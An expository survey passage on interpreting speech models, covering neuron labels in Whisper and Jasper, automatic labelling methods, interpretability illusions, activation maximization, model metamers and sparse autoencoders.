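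### Fifty neurons in Whisper tiny

In *Interpreting OpenAI's Whisper*, Ellena Reid (2023) ran 10,000 two-second clips through Whisper tiny and amplified the audio around each neuron's strongest response. Reid's table lists the first 50 feed-forward neurons in the third of the four encoder layers, with labels for 40 of them.

| Kind of label | Neurons | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| One speech sound or short sequence | 28 | "m", "w", "th", "st", "eer" |
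| Several speech sounds | 9 | "j/ch/sh", "b/d", "vowels" |
| Noise | 3 | white noise, a microphone turning on |
| No label | 10 | |

The labels are spellings, so "c/q" probably represents the single sound [k]. Sadov, in *Feature Discovery in Audio Models* (2024), looked up the same neurons and found that their strongest activations matched the table. This provides some replication, but Sadov already knew the labels. A stricter test would mix in random sets of clips and measure how often a listener hears a pattern in them.

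In a comment on the post, Reid (writing as EllenaR) reported finding nothing "listenable" in the first two encoder layers and guessed that these layers respond to frequency patterns. Neurons in the first decoder layer already seem to respond to groups of words. The top clips for one neuron include "cheese", "this salad" and "for lunch". Another neuron seems to respond to numbers, but its top ten clips also include "Amen Perth", so it may also respond to the ending "-th".

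Two encoder neurons each seemed to respond to a single sound at maximum activation. When Reid listened to clips from lower activation ranges, neuron 1 responded to "sh", "ch" and "j" in different ranges, and neuron 3 responded to both "c" and "g". Reid calls these neurons polysemantic.

Sadov repeated the test on neuron 1 and found "sh", "tr", "s", "ch" and "dr", but points out that these all sound somewhat like "j". A high activation could mean that a "j" is nearly certain, and a lower one that it is less certain. Similarly, [k] and [g] differ only in voicing, so a neuron that responds to both may detect sounds made with the back of the tongue. Neither neuron is a good example of polysemanticity if the term means responding to *unrelated* things.

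Sadov found the negative activations more troubling. The most negative activations of neuron 0 fall on "m", just like its most positive ones, and neuron 1 often dips to between −0.17 and −0.15 right before and after a strong positive response. However, the model's activation function may explain this. Each of these neurons outputs

$$\mathrm{GELU}(x) = x\,\Phi(x)$$

where $x$ is the neuron's input and $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $x$. The output is close to 0 for very negative inputs, reaches its lowest value of −0.17 at $x \approx -0.75$, and then rises. If the input climbs from −4 to 3 during a sound and falls back again, the output goes from about 0 through −0.17 to 3, and then back through −0.17. The most negative outputs would then mark the edges of the sound that the neuron detects, and there would be no need for a second meaning. Ranking clips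 by $x$ instead of the output would avoid the problem. Cammarata and colleagues did this for their image model.

### Longer words and fewer gendered units in Jasper

In 2021, researchers applied the method to Jasper, whose encoder has ten blocks of five convolutional layers. For each unit, they collected the 20 half-second segments that activated it most and listed the most common words and phonemes in them. Units in early layers responded to simple sounds and phonemes. The researchers measured complexity by counting the phonemes in the words that activated each unit, and found that these words were longer in deeper layers.

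Part of this trend follows from the architecture, as it does in convolutional image classifiers, because early units receive only a small piece of the input. The word lists also don't show whether a unit detects the word "station" or a sequence of sounds it shares with "nation" and "patient".

Many units in early layers responded mostly to one speaker gender. The researchers counted a unit as gender-dominated if more than 90% of its top 20 segments (at least 19) came from one gender. With equal numbers of male and female segments, a unit with no preference would pass this threshold about once in 25,000 times, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Gender-dominated units were rarer in deeper layers, and the researchers concluded that deep layers discard information about the speaker.

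In *What does a network layer hear?*, Li, Yuan and Lee (2019) provide some support using a different method. They trained a model to turn a speech recogniser's activations back into sound, and heard differences between speakers gradually disappear in deeper layers.

But the Jasper result alone doesn't show that information about gender is gone. Top examples show only how strongly single units depend on gender, so they can miss information spread across a layer. If a hundred units each respond slightly more to female voices, women may not dominate any unit's top 20 examples, yet a probe on the whole layer could combine the units and identify gender easily. This could be why probes can still detect gender deep in Whisper's encoder.

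In *Property Neurons in Self-Supervised Speech Transformers*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2024) used MelHuBERT, a version of HuBERT that takes spectrograms as input. At every frame, they counted the 1% of neurons in a layer with the largest activations (about 31 of 3,072) as active. They then calculated how often each neuron was active during each phone. This method uses all the labelled frames instead of the 20 most extreme ones, but it needs recordings with phone labels.

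Similar phones activated similar sets of neurons, most clearly in layer 8 of 12. The sets for different genders and pitch ranges were most distinct in the first two layers and again in the last. The steady decline in Jasper therefore does not occur in all speech models.

Lin and colleagues also tested whether such neurons matter in a MelHuBERT model fine-tuned to identify speakers. Erasing the contribution of the "female" neurons raised the error rate by 18.6 points for women and 4.1 for men. Erasing the "male" neurons raised it by 22.4 points for men and 2.2 for women. This is stronger evidence than any list of top clips because it shows that the neurons affect the model's output.

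### Automatic labels for neurons

In vision, automatic labelling goes back to Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*. They used images in which people had marked the pixels that belong to each of 1,197 concepts, such as a colour, a texture or a lamp. For each unit, they kept the positions where its activation was in the top 0.5% and compared this area with the marked area for each concept:

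$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{\text{area in both}}{\text{area in either}}$$

A unit counts as a detector for its best-matching concept if the score exceeds 0.04. The speech equivalent of marked pixels would be the start and end times of phones. If [m] takes up 3% of all frames, a unit whose top 0.5% of frames all fall within [m] would score 0.5/3 = 0.17. A unit with only 27% of its top frames within [m] would still pass the threshold. That is nine times the rate expected by chance, but the other 73% would fall outside [m], so passing the threshold doesn't make a unit monosemantic.

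For text, OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to write the labels. GPT-4 receives text on which a neuron is active, writes an explanation, and then predicts the neuron's activations on other text from the explanation alone. The explanation's score measures how well these predictions match the actual activations. Of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2, just over 1,000 (about one in 300) had explanations that scored at least 0.8. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) found high error rates even among the explanations in which GPT-4 was most confident.

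*AND* (Audio Network Dissection; Wu, Lin and Weng, 2024) brought automatic labelling to audio. A captioning model describes every clip in the dataset. A language model then summarizes the captions of the clips that activate a neuron most and, separately, the captions of those that activate it least. The method deletes any point that appears in both summaries, such as "clear sound" when every clip is a clean recording.

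The method was tested on three classifiers using ESC-50, a collection of 50 kinds of everyday sounds such as dogs and sirens. Each neuron in the last layer corresponds to one known class, so its correct label is known. The best version of the method, which matches captions to a fixed list of concepts, named all 50 neurons correctly in a classifier trained entirely with supervision. It named 76% correctly in a self-supervised model after fine-tuning, and 58% when only the last layer of that model was trained on labels.

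Neurons in the middle layers have no known correct descriptions to check the summaries against, so Wu and colleagues needed human judgement. They first tried crowd workers, whose descriptions were unsatisfactory, probably because it is hard to describe what a group of sounds has in common. The researchers then rated the summaries for 120 neurons themselves, using five clips for each neuron, and gave an average score of 3.49 out of 5. Bau and colleagues used crowd workers successfully for images, but those workers had an easier task because they only had to accept or reject a given phrase.

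Faisal, Ta and colleagues (2026), in *AR&D*, extended the approach to Qwen2-Audio. They argue that a high average activation is a poor way to choose audio clips, because it can come from one brief burst. Their score multiplies the average by coverage, the share of time steps at which the unit is active. Suppose a unit has strength 10 in 5% of clip A and strength 0.5 in 80% of clip B:

| | Average | Coverage | Score |
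|---|---|---|---|
| Clip A | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| Clip B | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.320 |

The average favours A, and the combined score favours B. Favouring B makes sense for rain or laughter, but it works against units that detect phones. A [b] takes up only a small part of any clip, so even a perfect [b] detector would respond as in clip A. A ranking method that suits everyday sounds may therefore work poorly for speech.

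Experts rated Faisal and colleagues' labels for sparse features at 4.29 out of 5, compared with 2.13 for labels of raw units. But the raw units are a weak baseline because they come from the layer's output, where later layers can use any direction equally well, so there is little reason to expect a single unit to have its own meaning. Reid's neurons come from inside the feed-forward block, where the activation function acts on each neuron separately, which favors features that line up with single neurons.

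### How top examples mislead

A unit can appear to respond to different things depending on the dataset used to test it. The clearest example comes from BERT, a text model. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) examined the ten sentences that most activated each of 25 neurons in the model's last layer. For neuron 221, the top sentences from the website Quora were questions about the meaning of songs, those from Wikipedia described events and began with a date, and those from novels described people taking things out of pockets and briefcases. On average, each neuron showed 2.5 different patterns across four datasets.

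They also ranked sentences along random directions and had annotators look for patterns without knowing whether a set was random.

| Ten sentences chosen by | Sets where both annotators found a pattern |
|---|---|
| A neuron | 80% |
| A random direction | 82% |
| Chance | 14% |

Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to BERT placing similar sentences close together, while each dataset covers only part of the embedding space. As a result, the most extreme sentences in almost any direction tend to come from one neighbourhood and resemble each other. A pattern in a neuron's top ten sentences is therefore poor evidence that the neuron means something.

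The same comparison gave a different result in images. Bau and colleagues randomly rotated the last convolutional layer of an image classifier, which keeps all its information but mixes the units. The rotated units detected 80% fewer distinct concepts, so the original units were much more interpretable than random directions. The same rotation would be easy to try on Whisper's feed-forward neurons.

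Looking only at a unit's strongest activations can also miss what it responds to at lower ones. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) sampled 1,000 excerpts from the top 1% of each text neuron's activations, sorted them into five groups and labelled each group separately. A GPT-2 neuron that an earlier analysis had called possibly monosemantic responded to quantities, personal experiences and indefinite articles.

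*Neurons Speak in Ranges* (Haider, Rizwan and colleagues, 2025) reports a result even closer to Reid's. In one Llama neuron, news items with activations near the middle of the range for technology were about computer chips, while those with activations near the top also involved business, such as subscription plans. Changing a neuron only when its activation was in one topic's range did up to 25 percentage points less damage to other topics than switching the neuron off.

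Cammarata and colleagues checked one image unit across its full range of activations. One of them labelled over 800 images, sampled evenly across activation levels, without seeing the activations. Strong activations came almost entirely from curves, and weaker ones came from curves that were too flat or at the wrong angle. They conclude that the unit is not polysemantic, because its weak responses are a natural extension of the strong ones. The same test could settle the dispute over Whisper's neuron 1. Playing 800 two-second clips takes about 27 minutes, which is feasible for one neuron but not for a whole layer.

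### Which findings recur

There is good evidence that units in deeper layers of speech recognisers and image classifiers respond to more complex features. Jasper's units respond to simple sounds in early layers and longer words in later ones. In the image classifiers Bau and colleagues studied, units progress from colours and textures to objects and parts. In text, Haider and colleagues found that the activation ranges for different topics overlap heavily in GPT-2's early layers and begin to separate around layers 5 and 6. This fits the trend, but it measures how well neurons separate topics rather than how complex the topics are.

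The training objective also matters. Wu and colleagues called a neuron uninterpretable if too few of its top captions shared a theme. The share of such neurons fell with depth in the supervised audio classifier and stayed level in the self-supervised model. Part of the fall may come from the captions, which have few words for the acoustic patterns that early layers detect. Network Dissection had a similar problem. Its concepts cover few low-level patterns, and raters accepted 37% of its labels in the first layer and 71% in the last.

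Units that respond to several things also turn up in all three modalities, but how many count as polysemantic depends on the analyst's categories. *What Do Neurons Listen To?* (Kawamura, Niizumi and Ono, 2026) compared how neurons in a self-supervised audio model respond to two sound collections. The neurons specific to coughs in one collection overlapped more with those specific to dogs in the other than with those specific to coughs. A unit that responds to both is polysemantic if the categories are based on meaning, but it may not be if they are based on sound, because a cough and a bark can sound alike.

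In a close parallel from text, *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) found that 67.3% of the GPT-2 neurons it examined that detect a particular word respond to it regardless of which sense is meant. A metric based on meaning may classify such a neuron as polysemantic, although it consistently detects one written form. In speech, the same objection applies to Reid's two neurons and probably to many others, because sounds written with different letters often share most of their articulation.

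The inputs that activate a neuron most strongly can make it look more selective than it is. This is a general risk, but how often it happens in speech models is unknown, and the evidence for it is mainly Reid's two examples. The dataset illusion may be less serious for phone detectors than for BERT's neurons, because almost any large collection of English speech contains all the phones of English, while Quora has few sentences about briefcases. Kawamura and colleagues provide some indirect support for this. They found that neurons specific to female voices in one speech collection overlapped mainly with neurons specific to female voices in another, and the same was true for male voices. A supervised model with the same architecture showed almost no such overlap.

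## Do synthesized images and sounds reveal what a network has learned?

The natural clips or pictures that most activate a unit also contain things that don't drive it, which is why a curve detector can look like a clock detector. Researchers can instead start from noise and change it until the unit responds strongly, hoping the result contains only what drives the unit. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) describes this isolation as the method's purported advantage over natural examples.

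### Following the gradient

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, present the method, activation maximization, as an optimization problem. If $a(x)$ is the unit's activation on input $x$, the goal is to find

$$x^* = \arg\max_x a(x)$$

The network's weights stay fixed, and only the input changes. Starting from random values, a program repeats the step

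$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \epsilon\,\frac{\partial a(x_t)}{\partial x_t}$$

For each pixel or audio measurement, the derivative gives how much the activation would change if that value rose slightly. The constant $\epsilon$ sets the step size. The procedure reaches a nearby maximum of the activation, which may not be the highest one.

With an image classifier, this usually produces something that looks like noise, even though the classifier may confidently label it "bell pepper". A rough calculation shows why. An image of 227 by 227 pixels in three colours consists of 154,587 numbers. If a unit added them up with weights of 0.01 or −0.01, changing every number by 0.01 in the favourable direction would raise the activation by about 15, although a viewer would hardly notice the change. Real units are not this simple, but they can also add up many tiny changes that don't form a visible pattern. According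 to *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025), the gradient also tends to favour fine-grained patterns, while photographs consist mostly of smoother ones.

To get recognizable pictures, researchers subtract a penalty $R(x)$ that is large for unnatural images:

$$x^* = \arg\max_x \big(a(x) - R(x)\big)$$

A common penalty adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, which discourages speckle. Another technique shifts, rotates or rescales the picture slightly before each step, so that only patterns that survive these changes can build up. *Feature Visualization*, an influential 2017 article on the image method, combines several such techniques. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023) instead fixes the strength of each spatial frequency at its average in natural images and optimizes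 only how the frequencies line up.

Hand-designed penalties mostly improve local texture. A picture for "bell pepper" may still show several fragments of pepper scattered across the image, and it is unclear whether the classifier ever learned the shape of a whole pepper. A stronger constraint uses a generator $G$, a network trained to turn a short code $h$ into a realistic image. The search then runs over codes:

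$$h^* = \arg\max_h \big(a(G(h)) - R(h)\big)$$

The generator makes the pictures much more realistic but also harder to interpret. If a picture shows a whole pepper, the classifier may respond to whole peppers, or only to shiny green skin, with the generator supplying the rest. Nguyen and colleagues also found that these pictures resemble the natural images that most activate the unit, so the pictures may add little to a list of those images.

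### Two attempts on speech

Soomro, Kanervisto and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Debugging Deep Neural Networks by Generating Speech Utterances*, compared optimizing spectrograms directly with optimizing them through a generator. They used a convolutional classifier that recognises 35 spoken commands, such as "left" and "two", from mel spectrograms, with 82.75% accuracy on test recordings. In the direct method, they started from random spectrograms and followed the gradient towards a chosen command. With the generator, they searched over the codes of a decoder they had trained to reconstruct spectrograms of the same commands.

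They made 10,000 attempts per command with each version and tested the results on a second classifier that had the same design but was trained separately. They used a vocoder to turn some of the spectrograms into sound, and online listeners rated how clear the sounds were from 1 to 5.

| | Direct optimization | With the decoder |
|---|---|---|
| First classifier gives the intended command | 96.8% | 92.1% |
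| Second classifier gives the intended command | 7.6% | 67.5% |
| Commands with average clarity above 1.5 | 1 of 35 | 23 of 35 |
| Average clarity when starting from real speech | 3.58 | 2.97 |

Random guessing would give the second classifier about 2.9% accuracy, so direct optimization mostly found patterns that work on only one trained network. The decoder's 67.5% is much closer to the accuracy such a classifier reaches on real speech. However, spectrograms optimized for "up", "tree" and "go" often became other commands.

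The clarity ratings are weaker evidence because listeners saw the intended word before rating each sound. For most commands, even the decoder's sounds were far from clear speech. The decoder does worse in the last row because it blurs any recording it rebuilds. A good rating in that row provides little evidence about the classifier, because the sound was already speech before optimization began.

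The decoder raises the same doubt as an image generator. It learned from recordings of the 35 commands, so it could produce a complete "left" even if the classifier only needed the [l]. Removing parts of the synthesized sound and checking whether the classifier still responds would help to distinguish the sounds the classifier uses from those the decoder added.

In *Gradient-Adjusted Neuron Activation Profiles for Comprehensive Introspection of Convolutional Speech Recognition Models*, Krug and Stober (2020) examined neurons inside the network instead of its output. Their recogniser has 11 convolutional layers and predicts letters from spectrograms. For a given phoneme, they picked the five neurons in a layer whose activation rose or fell most in response to it in real recordings. They then optimized a single input for all five, with a mild penalty on large values.

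In the second layer, the optimal input for /AE/, the vowel in "cat", had high energy around 700 and 1900 Hz. These are the vowel's typical formants, the resonances of the vocal tract that distinguish vowels. The optimal input for /T/ had several quick drops in energy across most frequencies, as one would expect from a short burst of sound.

These pictures make phonetic sense, but they add little to the natural examples. Krug and Stober chose the neurons because they responded to /AE/, and the averages of real spectrograms already showed the same two formants. In deeper layers, the optimal inputs became repetitive patterns that differed between phonemes but didn't look natural. Krug and Stober left these out, suggesting that stronger regularization might make them look better but could also make them misleading. The published pictures therefore show that the method can work close to the input,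 but not whether it works in deeper layers.

Both studies used convolutional networks. There seem to be few attempts, if any, to synthesize preferred sounds for transformers such as HuBERT or Whisper. No technical barrier prevents this, since researchers can compute the gradient from any unit in these models back to the sound. Recent work on them mostly starts from real recordings, as *Interpreting OpenAI's Whisper* and Lin and colleagues did. *AudioSAE* averaged the spectrograms of real clips to look for features that mark the beginning or end of a word. *Enhancing How Large Audio-Language Models Hear* (2026) uses artificial sound, but only as a baseline. It scores each neuron by its highest activation on a real clip minus its highest activation on random noise of the same length and similar volume.

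McCallum and Grierson (2026), in *Feature Encoding in VAE-based Audio Decoders*, passed simple, hand-designed sounds through networks that generate music. With pulse trains, the average correlation between a neuron's activation and the tempo was 0.76. With natural music, the average correlation across pitch, tempo and two measures of timbre was only 0.25. Responses to simple artificial sounds can therefore make a network's processing of natural sounds look more orderly than it is, and this may apply even more to sounds optimized to excite the network.

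Results from vision models suggest that transformers may be harder to visualize. Zhu and Cangelosi applied one method to three convolutional networks and a vision transformer. All four produced recognizable patterns for classes such as ladybugs, but the transformer's were more diffuse and lacked clear boundaries.

### Metamers from ten vision models and two speech models

*Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (Feather, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) comes closest to a controlled comparison between images and speech. A model metamer is a synthesized input that produces nearly the same activations in a chosen layer as a natural input does. For example, if a layer recorded only how loud each second of sound is, a synthesized hiss with the same changes in loudness as a spoken sentence would be a metamer of that sentence.

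Activation maximization can push a unit beyond anything that natural inputs produce. Metamers avoid this because their target is the activation pattern of a real photograph or recording. The procedure has five steps:

1. Run a natural input through the model and store its activations $A$ at one layer.
2. Start from white noise, which has activations $A'$ at the same layer.
3. Change the noise by gradient descent for 24,000 steps to minimize $\lVert A - A' \rVert / \lVert A \rVert$.
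4. Keep the result only if it matches the natural input far better than random pairs of natural inputs match each other, and if the model gives it the same label.
5. Ask people to identify it.

The synthesis does not penalise unnatural images or sounds, because the aim is to find which inputs the model treats as equivalent. If the model ignores the same differences that people do, such as changes in a photograph's lighting or in the speaker's voice, people should still recognise its metamers.

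| | Images | Speech |
|---|---|---|
| Standard models | 10 object classifiers | 2 convolutional word recognisers |
| Human task | Choose one of 16 categories | Name the middle word of a 2-second clip, from 793 options |
| Accuracy from guessing | 6.25% | 0.13% |
| Natural inputs to match | 400 | 400 |
| Participants | 22 for five models, 21 for the other five | 20 |

Both speech models first convert sound into a cochleagram, a fixed imitation of the ear's frequency analysis, and then pass it to a convolutional network. One of these networks uses the ResNet50 design, as does one of the vision models, so the comparison partly controls for architecture.

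In all twelve models, people recognised metamers from early layers well but those from late layers much less well. They nearly always misidentified metamers from the last layers, many of which looked or sounded like noise. The models still labelled these correctly by design, because two inputs that match at one layer of such a network also match at every later layer.

The late layers contain information about the word, since the model goes on to identify it. But many sounds that people would never hear as that word produce nearly the same activations. So even if a probe can accurately identify words from a layer's activations on natural recordings, this doesn't show that the layer responds to words as people do.

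Human recognition of the synthesized images also collapsed for four self-supervised vision models, so training on labels is not the cause in vision. Whether this holds for speech is unknown, because both speech models learned from labelled words. The vision results may not carry over to HuBERT or wav2vec 2.0, which learn to predict hidden parts of their input, because the self-supervised vision models learned instead to give similar activations to different crops of the same image.

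### What makes metamers more recognizable?

Adversarial training made metamers easier for people to recognise in both modalities. An adversarial perturbation is a change to the input that is too small for people to notice but alters the model's answer. In adversarial training, researchers search for such perturbations throughout training and teach the model to answer correctly despite them. People recognised the metamers of all five adversarially trained vision models better than those of the standard models. Training on random perturbations of the same size didn't have this effect.

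For the speech models, Feather and colleagues added the perturbations to either the waveform or the cochleagram. Perturbing the waveform made metamers more recognizable in four of five comparisons with standard models, while perturbing the cochleagram did so in every comparison and by a larger margin. Random perturbations again did not produce the same benefit. For every model, people still recognized late-layer metamers less well than natural images and recordings.

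Resistance to adversarial perturbations doesn't seem to explain why some models have more recognizable metamers than others. Among 25 adversarially trained vision models, more robust models did not have significantly more recognizable metamers. The adversarially trained speech models showed no obvious relationship either. Two versions of AlexNet were about equally robust, but people recognized the metamers of one much better. That version filters out fine detail before reducing the resolution of its activations, which prevents distortions known as aliasing.

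The researchers tested whether models share these invariances by giving each model's metamers to the other models in the same modality. Recognition by other models correlated strongly with recognition by people, across 219 model layers in vision and 144 in speech. If metamers from one layer looked like noise to people, other networks usually failed to recognise them too. Much of what each model ignores is therefore specific to that model, rather than something networks generally learn from photographs or speech. This agrees with Soomro and colleagues' finding that a second classifier recognised hardly any directly optimized commands.

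Metamers from the standard ResNet50 speech model transferred better to other models than those from its vision counterpart. Feather and colleagues suggest this may be because all the speech models share the same cochleagram stage. If so, the difference comes from how the models were built rather than from sound itself.

A follow-up in vision supports the idea that much of the problem lies in individual models. In *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*, Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025) optimized each image for several networks in turn. Other models recognized the late-layer metamers much better than usual when the images were optimized for four convolutional networks, but not when they were optimized for four standard transformers. Adversarially trained transformers produced natural-looking images that other models recognized poorly. The study used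 other networks and image-quality measures instead of human participants, so the convolutional result still needs to be confirmed with people. The same procedure could be used on HuBERT, WavLM and wav2vec 2.0 to test whether transformers cause the same difficulty in speech.

The collapse at late layers is among the best-supported findings so far in both vision and speech, because one group used the same synthesis procedure and similar acceptance criteria for both. Its size is harder to compare, because people can sometimes pick the right one of 16 categories from a badly distorted image but have almost no chance of guessing the right one of 793 words. The speech result also comes from only two architectures, both convolutional, so it provides little evidence about the models that most speech interpretability studies use.

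Feather and colleagues also tested whether a smoothness penalty would solve the problem. The penalty made AlexNet's metamers more recognizable, but less so than adversarial training did. It also made the activations harder to match. At AlexNet's first layer, only 2 of 400 metamers met the criteria under the strongest penalty.

It isn't obvious what penalty would keep synthesized audio natural. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar values, but an [s] is close to noise even in a natural recording, so a penalty on rough waveforms would also remove real speech. Image techniques such as random shifts don't transfer directly to spectrograms either, because shifting the frequency changes the sound.

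### Do natural examples explain units better?

Even recognizable synthesized images may be less useful than natural ones. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested this on InceptionV1 in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. They showed participants either synthesized or natural reference images for a channel, then asked which of two new photographs would activate it more.

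| Reference images | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| Synthesized | 82% |
| Natural | 92% |
| Guessing | 50% |

With natural references, participants were also more confident and, when correct, 3.7 seconds faster on average. Experts did no better than other people. With only one reference image, accuracy fell to 65% for synthesized images and 73% for natural ones.

Participants' 82% accuracy with synthesized images is far above chance, so those images contained useful information. The test may also favour natural references, because the new images were photographs from the same collection. A participant could match two pictures of dogs without working out which feature of the dogs activates the channel. The study therefore shows which kind of image is better for predicting responses to photographs, but not which is better for finding the cause of a response.

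Nobody seems to have run an equivalent test on sound. Natural clips would probably beat synthesized ones by a wider margin than natural images did, since listeners rated most directly optimized commands close to the bottom of the scale. But the test would be much slower. The fullest version of the image experiment showed nine strongly and nine weakly activating references at once, and a listener would have to play all 18 in every trial.

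### Are synthesized inputs reliable?

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) showed in *Don't trust your eyes* that one can change a unit's visualization almost without changing its behaviour on photographs. They built a unit that responds to feathers in photographs but whose activation-maximization image shows a donut. A small added classifier distinguishes photographs from synthesized images and switches between the two responses. Rearranging the visualizations of InceptionV1's whole last layer in this way lowered the network's accuracy by only 0.4 points. This requires someone to tamper with the network, so it matters mainly for auditors who have reason to distrust a developer.

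Geirhos and colleagues also tested an unmanipulated InceptionV1. If a synthesized "cat" explains how the network recognises cats, it should activate roughly the same units throughout the network as photographs of cats do. They measured this on a scale where 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes and 1 is the similarity between photographs of the same class. The visualizations scored close to 0 for about the first two-thirds of the layers, and similarity increased only in the last third.

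Their third, mathematical point is that one can infer little about a function's other values from the input that maximizes it. For example, two units could both reach their maximum activation of 1 on the same synthesized buzz, while one has an activation of 0.9 on every recording of [b] and the other only 0.1. Geirhos and colleagues prove that, for neural networks in general, knowing the inputs with the highest and lowest activations doesn't guarantee a correct prediction even of whether a new input's activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

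Visualizations can still be useful in practice, even though the proof rules out guarantees. In the experiment by Borowski and colleagues, people used them to predict activations with 82% accuracy. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using visualizations to generate hypotheses rather than confirm them, and combining them with natural examples. Newer methods may also help. *VITAL* (2025) optimizes an image so that its activations across several layers match the distribution found in real reference images. This addresses the mismatch in the early layers, but makes the result depend on which reference images the researchers choose.

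The mathematical argument also applies to sound, because it doesn't depend on what the input numbers represent. The tampering trick would probably work too, since directly optimized spectrograms look so different from real ones that a small classifier should detect them easily. Feather and colleagues found a similar mismatch in the early layers of one of their speech models. When they matched a recording's activations at a late layer, the activations at earlier layers generally remained different. Neither of the two speech optimization studies reports the similarity check, so it is unclear whether the decoder's commands activate the classifier's early layers as real ones do.

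### Why text resists the method

Activation maximization needs an input that can change by tiny amounts. A pixel can become slightly brighter and an air-pressure measurement slightly higher, but a token can't change slightly from "cat" toward "dog". Researchers can instead optimize the vectors that represent tokens inside the model, then replace each optimized vector with the nearest real token. However, *Fluent dreaming for language models* (Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar, 2024) points out that this replacement can remove most of the activation.

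Their alternative uses the gradient only to suggest token swaps, shortlisting the 512 most promising replacements for each position in a 12-token prompt. It then tries random single swaps from these lists, keeps the best prompts and repeats this 300 times. This alone produces gibberish, so the method also penalizes text to which a language model assigns low probability. It keeps several prompts at once, each with a different balance between strong activation and fluent text.

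One neuron in the language model Pythia-12B responded strongly to "for example", "i.e.", and the misspelling "exmaple", and even more strongly to several such phrases combined. Finding these triggers in natural examples would require a very large dataset, which is a good argument for synthesis even if natural examples are easier to interpret. But the highest activation ranged from 2.4 to 10.2 across 60 random starts, and many unrelated prompts could produce activations up to 5.

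Graham, Stevinson and colleagues (2025), in *ContextBench*, found that even leading methods still struggle to balance activation and fluency. In one task, a program had to rewrite a sentence in a story so that a model would call a politician's healthcare plan "rash" instead of "sound". The program produced a nearly meaningless sentence about shingles and fever, which made "rash" more likely in its medical sense.

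Unconstrained optimization therefore tends to produce unnatural inputs in images, speech and text. For text, a language model can score how natural a prompt is, and a person can read the result in seconds. Speech is easier to optimize than text, but the result is harder to constrain and slower to judge. Speech models that take discrete tokens, such as SpiritLM, would be both hard to optimize and slow to judge, because researchers would have to search by swapping tokens, as in text, and then turn the result into sound before judging it.

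## What features do sparse autoencoders find in speech models?

A single neuron in a speech model may respond to several sounds, and a sound synthesized to excite it is often unrecognizable. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a new, larger set of units from a layer's activations. Researchers hope each of these sparse features responds to one thing a listener can name.

### Training an SAE on frames

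*AudioSAE*, the largest study of speech encoders so far, mainly analyses HuBERT-base and Whisper-small. Both models have 12 encoder layers, each of which produces 768 numbers per frame. *AudioSAE* trains a separate SAE on every layer. The encoding step, $z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}} h + b_{\text{enc}})$, turns the 768 numbers of an activation $h$ into the strengths of 6,144 features, eight times as many. The decoding step, $\hat h = W_{\text{dec}} z + b_{\text{dec}}$, reconstructs the activation from the dictionary vectors, which are the columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$.

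In the oldest version, $\sigma$ sets negative values to zero, and training minimizes

$$\lVert h - \hat h \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|$$

The first term measures the reconstruction error. The second makes the features sparse, but it also weakens the features that stay active. A top-k SAE avoids this weakening by dropping the second term and keeping only the $k$ largest entries of $z$ for each frame. A batch top-k SAE applies the limit to a whole batch of frames, so some frames can use more features than others.

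For example, suppose the limit is two features per frame. A silent frame has candidate features with strengths 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1, and a frame from a [b] has candidates with strengths 3.0, 2.0 and 1.5. Top-k keeps the two strongest from each frame, while batch top-k keeps the four strongest across both frames, one from the silence and three from the [b].

*AudioSAE* uses batch top-k with an average of 50 active features per frame, or 0.8% of the dictionary. Each SAE trained for 200,000 steps on batches of 2,500 frames, for a total of 500 million frames, or just under 2,800 hours of audio. About 40% of the frames came from speech, 45% from music and 15% from other sounds. HuBERT-base was trained only on audiobooks, so more than half of its SAE's training frames came from kinds of audio that were absent from HuBERT's own training data.

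Low reconstruction error doesn't show that a sparse autoencoder (SAE) has found the right features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) tested SAEs on synthetic data where the true features were known. The SAEs explained 71% of the variance but recovered only 9% of the features.

### Phones, laughter and pauses

Many of the features researchers have named in speech models are phonetic. Parra (2025), in *Interpretable Sparse Features for Probing Self-Supervised Speech Models*, trained an SAE on HuBERT's last feed-forward layer and found that a small set of high-variance features consistently matched phonetic events. Sadov found phonetic features in both the smallest and the largest Whisper model, along with features for noises and pauses.

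| Model | Examples of what features respond to |
|---|---|
| Whisper tiny | "m", "ch/sh", "th", boundaries between words |
| Whisper large-v3 | "t/d", "s", "you", speech starting after silence, pauses where a comma belongs |
| Whisper-small | laughter, sighs, sneezes |
| HuBERT-base | whispering, laughter, the beginning and end of speech |

Sadov's first SAE for Whisper tiny had 200 features, fewer than the 384 dimensions of the activations it reconstructed. Its features tended to combine similar-sounding phonemes, as one would expect with so few features.

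Sadov also changed some features while Whisper was transcribing. Turning down the "th" feature removed "th" from several places in a transcript, and multiplying the comma feature by 100 filled the transcript with commas. This is better evidence than listening to clips because it shows that the features can affect the output. But Sadov showed both effects on the same recording, and a factor of 100 takes the comma feature far outside its normal range.

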